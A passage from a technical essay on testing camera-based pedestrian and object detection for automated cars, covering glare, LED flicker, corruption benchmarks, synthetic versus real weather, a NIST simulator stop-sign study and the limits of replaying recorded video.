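nₜ = ρ × nₜ₋₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × εₜ

keeps the strength constant while ρ controls how long a pattern lasts. With ρ = 0, every frame gets new noise, and with ρ = 1 the first pattern stays frozen. With ρ = 0.97, the correlation with the original pattern falls to one half after about 23 frames, or three quarters of a second.

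Whether noise persists across frames matters more for networks that combine several frames, as Chauffeur does. Averaging nine aligned frames reduces noise that is redrawn for each frame to a third of its strength, but leaves a fixed pattern unchanged. Such a network could pass a test with redrawn noise and fail with a dirty lens, even if both disturb each frame equally.

Fresh noise can also mislead an analyst who looks back through earlier frames. If a box flickers orange, the cause may be the hedge or an unlucky draw of noise in those frames. A constant blur avoids this problem because any change in the result must come from the scene or the system. With noise, the tester should repeat the altered run with different random draws. Losing a pedestrian in nine draws out of ten points to a weakness, but a single loss may not be worth investigating. Ansys has not published whether Hologram repeats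 its runs or how its perturbations behave over time.

### Thirty times faster than what?

Ansys Advantage claims that SCADE Vision speeds up "detection discovery (versus manual data analysis)" 30-fold. Econ Engineering's page restates this as finding edge cases 30 times faster, which is a different claim because a single weakness can cause hundreds of missed detections. Neither company provides supporting data.

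The amount of work left after the claimed 30-fold saving depends on what "manual data analysis" means. If it means labelling every object, which takes 800 hours per hour of video, about 27 hours of work remain for each hour of video. If it means one person watching the video at normal speed, two minutes remain. An engineer who needs ten seconds to judge a flagged frame could review about 9,600 frames in 27 hours but only 12 in two minutes. Ansys Advantage describes the set of frames to review as significantly smaller but gives no number.

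The claim also omits details of the detector, the amount of video, the share of flags that were real failures, and the failures the tool missed. A fast search is of little use if most of its flags are false alarms or if it misses people the system never detects.

A fair trial could use video that people have already labelled, with the labels hidden from the participants. Three teams would work for the same number of hours. One would use Hologram, another would review the video by hand, and the third would use a simple program that flags flickering detections in the original run alone. The labels would then show how many distinct failures each team found and how many all three missed. The third team is important because its program is easy to write, and Hologram's second run is worth the extra computing time only if it finds failures that such a program misses.

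## Street lights as an edge case

Koopman's 2018 slides on Hologram include a failure in which a detector missed a person next to a light pole. Street lights are common, but they can disturb a camera system in two unrelated ways. The pole is part of the background from which the detector has to separate people, and after dark the lamp also changes the brightness and colour of the picture. A tester can move or recolour a pole in a recording, but much of the lamp's effect occurs in the lens and sensor before the video is recorded.

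### A person next to a pole

The slide does not identify the detector, how often the failure occurred, or what caused it. At least three hypotheses could explain the failure.

The person's outline may have merged with the pole's. If the person's coat is about as dark as the pole, there is hardly any edge between them in the image, and the detector processes them as one wide shape that does not resemble a person. The same slide shows a false negative in front of a dark vehicle, which would fit this explanation.

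The pole may also have hidden one of the person's arms or legs. Another possibility is that the detector learned to discount poles, which are tall and narrow like distant pedestrians, by giving low scores to shapes next to a lamp bracket or a concrete base. If the training set contained few people beside poles, training would not have corrected this.

An engineer can separate the three by editing the pole and leaving the person alone:

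| Edit | Merged outlines | Hidden body parts | Learned to discount poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the pole | Score recovers | Score recovers | Score recovers |
| Make the pole much brighter or darker | Recovers | Stays low | Stays low |
| Blur the pole beyond recognition | Stays low | Stays low | Recovers |
| Move the pole to leave a narrow gap | Recovers | Recovers | Stays low |

Removing the pole shows only that it matters. Changing its brightness and blurring it are more informative, because each edit should help under only one of the explanations. If both edits help a little, both causes probably contribute.

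Removing or moving a pole that hides part of a person requires pixels missing from that frame, but the camera often records them a moment later. Suppose a pole stands 15 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, and a person stands 20 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, both appear 400 pixels from the centre of the picture. After the car drives forward for 0.3 seconds at 50 km/h, the pole is at 554 pixels and the person at 505. This 49-pixel gap is almost enough to fully uncover a person half a metre wide behind a pole 20 centimetres wide. If the person is standing still, the engineer can copy the missing parts from the later frame and resize them to fit.

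The edit itself may also change the score, so as a control, the engineer can make the same edit to a strip of wall on the person's other side. If the score changes just as much, the pole doesn't explain the change. She should repeat the test on several dozen people beside poles, since one person could be unusual in other ways.

### When the pole is the obstacle

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers struck a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. The crash report, reposted as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the time as 11:47 a.m. and the speed as 8 mph, so darkness was not a factor. Waymo recalled the software and map of 672 vehicles.

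Blurring or hazing old video could have exposed this fault only if the perception system was prone to losing the pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which the company filed with NHTSA, suggests a different problem. It lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
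- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Software can score only an object it has detected, so the second condition suggests that the system detected the pole but misjudged it. This is an inference, because the filing does not define the damage score, which presumably estimates how harmful a collision would be, and Waymo left the field for the cause blank. NHTSA (2024), in acknowledging the recall, wrote only that the system "could fail to avoid a pole or similar object", which fits either reading.

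If the inference is right, the pole would have appeared in both lists of objects, so a test that compares the lists would have flagged nothing. Comparing damage scores would also have missed the fault if the score was low in both runs. A simple rule that every pole above a certain thickness must have a high damage score could have revealed the fault in unaltered recordings.

The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) asks why peer review, simulation and road testing did not catch the low score. Its author guesses that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the problem arose only when it pulled to the side where there was a pole. Waymo addressed both parts of this combination by changing how the software responds to poles and adding hard road edges to the map.

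### What a lamp does to a picture

A lens scatters some of the light from a bright lamp across the rest of the picture. This scattered light, called glare, reduces contrast. Reflections inside the lens can also produce spots and streaks, known as lens flare. Hanji, Alam and colleagues (2021) point out in *HDR4CV* that a lamp can cause flare even when it is outside the camera's view. According to a white paper on automotive cameras from the engineering association IEEE (2018), many cameras automatically brighten the dark parts of a picture, which also brightens any faint ghost image of a headlight there.

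If I is the light from an object, as a share of the maximum the sensor can record, and V is the scattered light, the sensor receives

I′ = I + V.

Haze weakens the light from the object, but glare leaves it intact and adds to it. The contrast still suffers, because most cameras store brightness on a curve that gives dark tones more of the 256 levels. A common version is

stored value = 255 × I^(1/2.2).

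Suppose a dark coat has a brightness of 1 percent and the hedge behind it 4 percent. The camera stores them as 31 and 59, a contrast of 28 levels. If glare adds 20 percentage points to both, the camera stores 125 and 133, and the contrast falls to 8 levels.

Glare of 20 percent has a stored value of 123 on its own. A tester who adds artificial glare to a recording by adding 123 to both pixels gets 154 and 182, so the contrast is still 28 levels and the test is far too easy. The correct procedure is to convert the stored values back to light, add the glare, cap the result at the sensor's maximum and apply the curve again.

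Street lamps also light a road unevenly. An exposure that suits the bright patch under a lamp leaves a person between two lamps in the darkest few brightness levels. Raising the camera's gain amplifies the noise along with the signal. High-pressure sodium lamps can cause a similar loss. Their orange light contains little blue, so a blue coat looks almost black. Multiplying the blue values in the recording will mostly bring out noise.

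### Testing with real light

Hanji and colleagues measured such effects with the basic perturbation test, but changed the lighting physically instead of simulating it. They built street and tunnel scenes from cardboard and model cars at a scale of about 1:24, with miniature lamp posts. They photographed each scene from 100 camera positions, going through several kinds of lighting at each position before moving the camera. They first ran the detector YOLOv3 on the evenly lit pictures and used its boxes as the reference for the same views in other light.

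The table gives the average IoU between the boxes in each kind of light and the reference boxes:

| Scene | Night | Bright light and deep shadow | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Street, camera moving along it | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Street, camera moving diagonally | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Darkness impaired detection more than glare did. Hanji and colleagues think that underexposure contributed more to this than noise, and that glare had little effect because the objects were far from the bright light. In a separate scene with cardboard faces, none of three face detectors found the faces under the light source. A street lamp may therefore affect detection most when a pedestrian appears close to it in the image.

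The scores are a weak measure of pedestrian detection. Hanji and colleagues compared the combined area of the detected boxes with the combined area of the reference boxes, so a model bus counted for far more than a model person, and a detector could miss several small figures and still score 0.90.

*DarkDriving* (2026) contains 9,538 matched pairs of day and night images from a 69-acre closed driving ground. The images in each pair are aligned to show the same view, and the dataset's tasks include object detection. A tester could use the pairs to look for objects that a detector finds by day but misses at night. Night-time video from ordinary roads remains scarcer. In *NightSteps*, Takken and You (2026) collected dashcam footage from six cities because little was known about how well software predicts at night whether a pedestrian will cross.

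### Flare and detection

Research on lens flare has mostly aimed to make photographs look better. *PaniCar* (2025) notes that earlier studies measured image quality rather than detection, used single pictures rather than video, and considered the steady light of street lamps. *PaniCar* instead examines flashing emergency lights. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds*, an article on research by Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu, reports that a detection score fluctuates when such lights are on. According to *PaniCar*, adding a tracker did not solve the problem.

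Steady lamps can produce a similar rhythm because the car moves past them. *Learning to Remove Lens Flare in Event Camera* (2025) highlights sequences from Zurich in which flare surges each time the vehicle passes under a street light. An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, but an ordinary camera passing the same lamps could show similar surges. With lamps 30 metres apart, a car travelling at 50 km/h would pass one about every 2.2 seconds. Artificial flare that stays fixed in the picture or changes at random between frames would not reproduce this pattern.

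*FlareX* (2025) includes examples in which flare hid bicycles and motorcycles from a detector or made it classify bicycles as motorcycles. The detector identified them correctly after a program removed the flare. These are a few selected pictures, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

Extra light can also make a person easier to see. In *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026), researchers attacked the comma 3X, a commercial driver-assistance device, by aiming a pulsed light at its camera. The part of the image containing a pedestrian became about four times as bright and contrasted more with the background, while glare and a dark horizontal band hid some of the road. These are measurements of the image, so we can't tell from them whether a detector would have found the pedestrian.

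Testers who want many examples of flare have to add it artificially, usually by laying a flare pattern over a clean picture. *SLCFormer* (2025) criticises this simple overlay and varies the pattern with its position in the image, as a real lens does. *Disentangle Nighttime Lens Flares* (2025) goes further and claims that artificial training pairs cannot accurately reproduce how light travels through a set of lenses, especially light from lamps at night. Both papers propose alternatives, so they may overemphasise the faults of older methods. Still, a tester should compare artificial flare with real flare in a few pictures from the same camera before counting failures.

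### A saturated pixel has lost its value

Once a pixel reaches its maximum value, more light doesn't change it. For example, a simplified sensor that stores light in direct proportion, from 0 to 255, would store two parts of a lamp as 255 even if their brightness corresponded to values of 300 and 3,000.

Suppose a tester wants to know how the scene would look at half the exposure. A camera would record 150 and 255, since 1,500 is still above the limit. Halving the stored values gives 127.5 for both, so the darkened copy shows a flat grey patch where a camera would have recorded a bright centre and a darker rim. If a cyclist was riding in front of the glare and it pushed the cyclist's pixels to 255 as well, the cyclist's outline is missing from the recording.

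*LUCID* (2026) explains that intense flare may cover parts of a scene completely, so a generative model has to infer what was there. A plausible guess is useful for photographs but unsafe as ground truth, because the model may fill in an empty road where there was a cyclist.

Saturation is easy to add to a recording but can't be removed, so a tester should start with well-exposed video and add the lamp. But daytime video is a poor starting point for a night scene because the sun has lit the places that should be dark.

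Hanji and colleagues avoided the loss by taking 13 pictures from each position, with exposures from 0.2 to 819.2 milliseconds. Some pictures captured detail in the lamps and others in the shadows, so a program could combine them and simulate other exposures. The 13 exposures add up to 1.6 seconds, which is far too long for a street with moving traffic. Automotive cameras can combine a few quick exposures within each frame, but IEEE warns that they often compress the result in ways that later software cannot reverse.

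### Lamps that pulse

A lamp on mains power usually brightens and dims twice in each cycle of the alternating current. That is 100 times a second in countries with a 50 Hz supply and 120 times in the United States, and people see a steady light. A camera takes only one sample per frame. For a lamp with frequency f and a camera with frame rate r, the recording shows a beat of

|f − n × r|,

where n is the whole number that makes the result smallest. At 100 Hz and 30 frames per second, this is 100 − 3 × 30 = 10 Hz. At 120 Hz it is zero, because every frame catches the lamp at the same point in its cycle. Bianco, Koonin and colleagues (2016), in *Hypertemporal Imaging of NYC Grid Dynamics*, used the effect on purpose. They filmed New York through a shutter running at 119.75 Hz, which turned the 120 Hz flicker of the city's lights into a beat of 0.25 Hz that a slow camera could follow.

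Not every lamp behaves this way. In *Computational Imaging on the Electric Grid*, Sheinin, Schechner and Kutulakos (2017) measured a range of bulbs and found that they pulsed at twice the mains frequency. LED bulbs ranged from nearly constant to strongly pulsing. Sodium, metal halide, mercury and fluorescent lamps dominated street lighting at the time. Fluorescent lamps with modern electronics flicker at 5 to 40 kHz, according to Bianco and colleagues, which is too fast to matter for a normal exposure. *What the Flicker is going on here?* (2024), a paper from a US national laboratory, attributes problematic flicker to only some LED systems, including some outdoors or on vehicles.

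The exposure time determines how much flicker reaches the recording. If the brightness follows a sine wave of frequency f, an exposure of T seconds preserves a fraction |sin(πfT)/(πfT)| of the variation. At 100 Hz, that is 98 percent for 1 millisecond, 64 percent for 5 milliseconds and zero for 10 milliseconds. Cameras tend to use longer exposures at night, when street lamps are on, so the recorded flicker from mains-powered lamps will often be weak.

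Many LEDs have a different and more serious effect. Their electronics dim them by switching them fully on and off, whereas a sodium or fluorescent lamp on mains power generally never goes completely dark. TIER IV's *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?*, a guide from a maker of automotive cameras, lists traffic signals, electronic signs, headlights and tail lights as sources of LED flicker. If such a light is on for a fraction D of each cycle, the share of exposures that miss it entirely is

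1 − D − f × T,

or zero if the result is negative. For a light pulsed at 90 Hz and lit a quarter of the time:

| Exposure | Exposures that miss the light |
|---|---|
| 1 ms | 66% |
| 3 ms | 48% |
| 5 ms | 30% |
| 9 ms | 0% |

TIER IV recommends an exposure of 11 milliseconds, about one full cycle of an LED flickering at 90 Hz. In bright daylight, an exposure that long would saturate an ordinary sensor, so the camera uses a shorter one, which can fall while the LED is off. A red LED signal can therefore be missing from a picture taken at noon, even though the driver sees it clearly.

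The 66 percent of frames that miss the light can be consecutive. At 30 frames per second, a light pulsed at exactly 90 Hz completes three cycles between frames, so the camera misses it in every frame or in none. If the true frequency is 90.1 Hz, the timing drifts through a full cycle in ten seconds, and the light is missing for 6.6 seconds in a row. A car at 50 km/h travels 92 metres in that time, so a tracker cannot bridge the gap as it would a single missed frame.

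A pulsed street lamp can also change how everything it lights appears on camera. IEEE explains that a camera that reads its rows one after another records dark bands across the picture, while one that exposes all rows together records frames of varying brightness. Flicker can make the camera's automatic exposure oscillate.

A tester can imitate some flicker effects by darkening a signal in selected frames, but she cannot recover a signal from a frame that missed it. She also cannot tell from one camera's recording what another camera would have captured. Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues (2021), in *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics*, list exposure time, readout order and the shape of the lamp's pulse among the factors that affect flicker. Neighbouring lamps may also pulse at different moments, because the grid supplies power in three staggered phases.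 Darkening the whole frame at once would misrepresent the flicker on such a street.

Sheinin and colleagues used these staggered pulses to separate the light of individual lamps, which let them show a scene with some of the lamps turned off. They needed a special camera synchronised with the mains and an almost motionless scene, and ordinary driving video has neither.

### Lamps mistaken for traffic signals

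Saturation can make a street lamp and a traffic signal look alike. If a red signal is bright enough to push the red, green and blue values of the pixels at its centre to 255, the centre becomes white and only the rim stays red. A lamp with a coloured rim could look much the same, particularly at a distance. TIER IV points out that cameras are the only main sensors that can detect a signal's colour, so lidar can't help read the signal.

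There is little evidence that this happens on the road. In the forum post *Purple Streetlights Are Seen As Green Traffic Lights*, a Tesla owner reports that the car's display showed purple street lamps as green signals, but the owner did not know whether the driving software also treated them as green. In a better-known case from the AI Incident Database, a Tesla repeatedly displayed traffic lights because it was following a truck carrying real traffic lights that were switched off. The car does not seem to have braked hard for them.

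Recorded video is well suited to testing whether perception software mistakes street lamps for traffic signals. A program can shift the colour of the lamps in a night recording towards red, amber or green and leave the real signals unchanged. The software should detect the same number of signals as in the original recording, so the only new labels needed are the positions of the lamps.

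## Standard corruption benchmarks and real bad weather

When testers choose their own alterations, as Tian and colleagues did when they added fog with Photoshop, other teams cannot compare results with theirs. A corruption benchmark fixes the images, the alterations, their severities and the scoring method, so anyone can run the same test on any detector. The score matters for road safety only if detectors that do badly in artificial fog or snow also do badly in real fog or snow, and the evidence for that is mixed.

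### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich set the pattern with a benchmark for networks that classify whole images. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted its 15 corruptions to detectors:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
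| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

They applied each corruption at five severities to Cityscapes street scenes and to two public collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO.

If P(c, s) is a detector's average precision on pictures with corruption c at severity s, its mean performance under corruption is

mPC = (1/15) × Σ_c [(1/5) × Σ_s P(c, s)],

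which is an average of 75 numbers. Dividing it by the average precision on unaltered pictures gives the relative performance under corruption:

rPC = mPC / P(clean).

The table shows the results for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector at the time:

| Collection | Clean | Corrupted (mPC) | Relative (rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| MS COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

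The loss was greatest on street scenes, which contain many small objects. This fits the earlier calculation that blur reduces the contrast of a distant person more than that of a near one.

One detector can have a higher rPC than another and still lose as many points under corruption. With a larger backbone (the part of the network that extracts features), Faster R-CNN's clean score on COCO rose from 36.3 to 41.3 and its corrupted score from 18.2 to 23.4. Both versions lost about 18 points, but rPC rose from 50 to 57 percent because the larger version had a higher clean score.

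### Current detectors on these tests

Newer detectors are more accurate on clean pictures, but their robustness has not improved at the same rate, according to *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which covers 61 detectors. The paper adds "3D" corruptions, which take the scene's depth into account, to the original 15. Detectors that did well on clean pictures generally also did better on corrupted ones. Under most corruptions, their scores were clearly lower but still reasonable. Under 3D fog and two kinds of 3D motion blur, even strong detectors failed almost completely.

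Recent detectors also seem to decline in much the same way as corruption gets more severe. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) compares YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR on corrupted COCO pictures, and all four get steadily worse. In *Differences in Detection* (2026), medium Gaussian noise still strongly affected a detector with a backbone designed for robustness. The noise also made the detector find some objects it had missed in the clean pictures. Hologram's altered run can, in rare cases, reveal a false negative in the same way. These are all research models that anyone can download, so the results do not show how a commercial robotaxi's software would perform.

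Severity numbers are an unreliable guide to how much an alteration changes a picture. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured this change in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. They collected 59 alterations from three sources and tested the detector YOLOv10 on 5,000 COCO pictures. Level 3 was barely measurable in some implementations and severe in others. Even within the standard set, elastic distortion changes the picture less at level 3 than at level 1 by all three of their measures.

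Michaelis and colleagues found a weak tendency for larger pixel changes to do less harm. Fog changes nearly every pixel but leaves local structure intact, whereas impulse noise changes only a few pixels and harms detection badly. A statement such as "robust up to severity 3" therefore means little unless the tester names the corruption and the software that produced it.

### What an average can hide

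Suppose detector A keeps 70 percent of its clean score under each of 15 corruptions, while detector B keeps 75 percent under 14 of them and detects nothing in fog. Both have an rPC of 70 percent, since 14 × 75 / 15 = 70, but detector B is useless on a foggy road.

Real detectors can be almost as uneven. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports that YOLO-World, which detects objects from text descriptions, scores close to zero at high severity under pixelation and all three kinds of noise. The average also gives each corruption the same weight, so noise makes up a fifth of the score and snow a fifteenth, regardless of the climate the car will drive in.

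Results under one corruption are also a poor guide to results under another. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting software, compares how models rank under different corruptions. Of 253 pairs of corruptions, only one had a rank correlation above 0.90, and seven more were between 0.80 and 0.90.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* therefore uses each detector's worst result across all corruptions at severity 3. This exposes detector B immediately, but it makes the score depend on a single corruption, which may be faulty. Elastic distortion, for example, moves parts of the picture, but the benchmark doesn't move the hand-drawn boxes to match. Becker and colleagues point out that some of the measured loss then comes from the test, not the detector. The worst-case score was also very low for every detector, so it hardly separates good ones from bad. An engineer choosing a detector needs the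 separate results for each corruption and severity.

### Does artificial weather predict real weather?

Michaelis and colleagues tested this with three versions of Faster R-CNN. One learned from ordinary pictures. Another learned from copies repainted with the textures of random paintings, which discourages a network from relying on texture. The last learned from both. They trained each version separately on Cityscapes and on clear-weather or daytime pictures from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving video, and then tested the BDD100K versions in real rain, in snow and at night. The table gives average precision:

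| Training pictures | Cityscapes, corrupted | Real rain | Real snow | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Repainted | 14.7 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
| Both | 17.2 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

Training on both kinds of picture helped in every column, recovering about 21 percent of what the detector had lost under artificial corruption, 14 percent in real snow and 12 percent at night. But the repainted version scored higher than the ordinary one on the corrupted Cityscapes pictures and well below it in all three real conditions. A developer who chose between these two versions by the artificial score would have picked the worse one for real weather.

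The real conditions were also fairly mild. Many of the "rainy" pictures showed only a wet road, and rain lowered the ordinary version's score by less than 1 percent. The fog test used artificial fog because BDD100K's validation set had only 13 foggy pictures. Test sets of real bad weather are still small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions a fog set, Foggy Driving, with 101 images.

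Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, tested five detectors in harsher real conditions. They trained them on clear daytime pictures from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a collection of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Average precision fell by 0 to 3 percent in fog, 19 to 35 percent in rain, 16 to 24 percent in snow and 50 to 63 percent at night. For YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather, the losses were:

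| | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1% | 6% | 0% | 22% |
| People | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| Buses | 0% | 52% | 58% | 78% |
| Trucks | 0% | 21% | 38% | 91% |
| All four classes | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |

The average is misleading here too, because it makes YOLO11m seem unaffected by fog when its score for people fell by a tenth. A higher score for buses offset that drop, but it was based on only 23 buses in the foggy pictures. Darkness mainly caused false negatives. At night, the share of people the model found fell from 55 to 36 percent, while the share of its "person" reports that were correct hardly changed.

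These losses may not be due only to weather, because the clear pictures come from BDD100K and the others from ACDC, so the roads, vehicles and cameras also differ. Easier scenes may have offset some of the harm from fog. The near-total failure under 3D fog in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* therefore does not directly contradict the very small loss in ACDC's real fog, especially as the fog may not have been equally thick. The difference does show that "performance in fog" means little without a measured visibility.

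The most direct comparison of artificial and real weather concerns segmentation models rather than detectors. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took models trained on Cityscapes and measured their accuracy both on corrupted Cityscapes pictures at severity 3 and on ACDC. They then calculated how closely the two sets of results were correlated, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation:

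| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The worst result across the 15 corruptions tracked performance in real conditions slightly better than the average did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, though not for every condition.

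That conclusion is too favorable. They correlated absolute accuracy, and a generally better model tends to score higher on both tests even if artificial and real weather harm it in unrelated ways. Comparing the share of clean accuracy that each model keeps would be a stricter test. Artificial frost also predicted real fog much better than artificial fog did, which is suspicious.

Two of the weak results have plausible explanations. The benchmark's fog, like uniform haze, does not vary with distance. Its brightness corruption makes pictures brighter, so there was little reason to expect it to imitate night.

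How realistic artificial weather looks does not establish how well it predicts model performance in real weather. Artificial snow gave the best correlation even though people can see that it differs from real snow. *CrowdCC* adjusts its artificial rain and snow until certain image statistics match those of real weather, but it acknowledges that this does not show whether model rankings carry over. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses human judges to assess the fog's realism and, separately, a detector to measure how useful the fog is for training.

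There appears to be no correlation study for detectors as broad as the one by Agnihotri and colleagues. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* repeats the claim that artificial corruptions can stand in for real ones, but it tested detectors only on artificial ones. An engineer can reasonably use such a benchmark to find weaknesses worth investigating, but needs pictures of real fog to rank two detectors for use in fog.

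### Training on the test

Michaelis and colleagues published the code for their corruptions, so any developer can add the same corruptions to the training pictures, although the rules forbid it. Developers may use the 15 corruptions only for the final test, and they have four others, such as speckle noise and Gaussian blur, for checking progress. Developers submit their own scores, so the rule depends on their honesty. Speckle noise and Gaussian blur also resemble some of the test corruptions, so even a developer who follows the rules can tune a detector towards the test.

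A narrow improvement can raise the score considerably. Suppose training Faster R-CNN on the three kinds of noise raises its average precision on Cityscapes by 18 points for each, but leaves it unchanged on clean images and on the other 12 corruptions, including fog, snow and blur. The mPC rises by 3 × 18 / 15 = 3.6 points, from 12.2 to 15.8, and the rPC rises from 33 to 43 percent.

Geirhos and colleagues found that robustness to one corruption does not carry over to others, which supports this objection. *DA-RAW* (2023) also states that methods based on synthetic weather become less effective in real weather, which is more complex and varied. This claim is background for the paper's own alternative method, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment.

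However, training on artificial weather can improve detection in real weather. Michaelis and colleagues cite work by Volk and colleagues, who added synthetic rain to a detector's training pictures and reported better results in real rain. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites a similar result for lidar, where training on physically simulated fog improved detection in real fog. Training on the repainted pictures, which used none of the 15 corruptions, also improved results under corruption, so a detector can score higher without training on the test corruptions.

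These findings are compatible because training on artificial rain can help in rain without helping against blur. The benchmark score rises whether or not the gain extends to other conditions. To check whether it does, a tester can keep some corruptions secret and add images of real weather that the developer has never seen. Banning training on artificial rain would also keep the score meaningful, but developers would lose a useful method.

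### A stop sign in simulated weather

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues from the US standards institute NIST asked whether a detector finds an object early enough for the car to stop. They used the driving simulator CARLA instead of altering recorded pictures. In each scenario, a car approaches a stop sign at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h) and does not brake in response to the detectors, so the test is effectively open-loop.

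Five detectors, all trained on COCO, look for the sign: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. The study sets scores below 0.20 to zero and then calculates the mean and standard deviation of the five scores at each distance. A large standard deviation means that the detectors disagree. The mean must reach 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance and must then stay at or above that value. For a speed of s km/h, a reaction time of r seconds and a friction coefficient f, the stopping distance in metres is

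s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f).

At 30 mph on dry asphalt this is about 25.6 metres.

Vassilev and colleagues first ran 972 scenarios. They combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 scenarios had more extreme weather and additional obstacles or alterations to the sign. Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect of the weather settings. The examples include:

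| Scenario | Mean score at the stopping distance | Distance at which the mean reliably exceeds 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | Under 14 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Clear weather, altered sign | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Dense fog, low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

On the rainy night, the mean score rose to 0.68 at 16.6 metres and then fell to 0.55 at 13.6 metres, even though the car was getting closer to the sign. Such a drop could make the software stop braking. Disagreement between the five detectors did not always indicate a failure, because the standard deviation of their scores is also small when all of them miss the sign.

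The study reports that many scenarios went well but does not give the share that failed. A single detector can also cause a scenario to fail. If four detectors score the sign at 0.90 and the fifth misses it, the mean is 0.72 and the scenario fails, even though a car using any of the other four might have stopped. Equal scores from different detectors also may not mean the same thing. Mahin and colleagues found that the scores of their YOLO detectors closely matched the share of detections that were correct, while DETR's were far off.

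The test is too lenient in rain, however, because it still uses the stopping distance for a dry road. The study's formula gives a stopping distance of about 51 metres on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25. A scenario can pass when the detectors first recognise the sign at 30 metres, even though the car would stop about 20 metres past it.

Vassilev and colleagues then made two runs with a real, human-driven test vehicle towards a stop sign partly hidden by someone standing in front of it. At 10 mph, the mean score passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at about 7 metres, just before the 6-metre stopping distance. At 25 mph, the score was practically zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and did not reach 0.75 until about 13 metres.

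The two runs confirm that a partly hidden sign can cause late detection and sudden drops in score outside the simulator, but the study reports no run in fog, rain or darkness, so they can't confirm its findings about weather. This gap is serious because Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA's weather effects are simplified and that its camera lacks the motion blur of a real one at speed. Two runs therefore can't support their broader claim that the simulation accurately reflects real-world robustness.

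## The same perturbations on recordings and on a moving car

A human drove the real car in both of the runs that Vassilev and colleagues made with it, so these were open-loop tests, like any replay of a recording. To find out how much the missing feedback matters, researchers have run similar tests with and without it, first in simulators and then, in 2026, on a public street.

### What a replay leaves out

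Suppose a car recorded video while driving at a constant 15 m/s (54 km/h). During the replay, the software detects a hazard and commands braking at 5 m/s². After t seconds of braking, a car that obeyed the command would be 2.5t² metres behind the point where the camera recorded that frame.

| Time since braking began | Speed the car should have | Distance behind the recorded viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
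| 0.2 s | 14 m/s | 0.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 12.5 m/s | 0.6 m |
| 1 s | 10 m/s | 2.5 m |
| 2 s | 5 m/s | 10 m |
| 3 s | 0 m/s | 22.5 m |

If a parked van is 30 metres ahead when braking begins, the recorded camera reaches it after two seconds and the van leaves the picture. The braking car would still be 10 metres from the van at that point, so the replay can't show whether the software would have kept detecting it until the car stopped.

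Steering causes a similar problem. If the software moves the car 0.5 metres to the left and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres ahead should move 1,000 × 0.5 / 10 = 50 pixels to the right in the picture. An object 40 metres ahead should move only 12.5 pixels, so a tester can't correct the view by shifting the whole picture. Turning the camera is easier to imitate, because a turn of one degree moves everything near the centre by about 17 pixels at any distance.

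Small steering errors also grow. If the front wheels point too far to one side by an angle δ, a car with speed v and wheelbase L drifts sideways by about

v² × tan δ × t² / (2L).

At 20 km/h, a steering error of 1° makes a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase drift 0.1 metres in one second and almost 0.9 metres in three. This drift never appears in a replay because the camera stays on the original driver's path.

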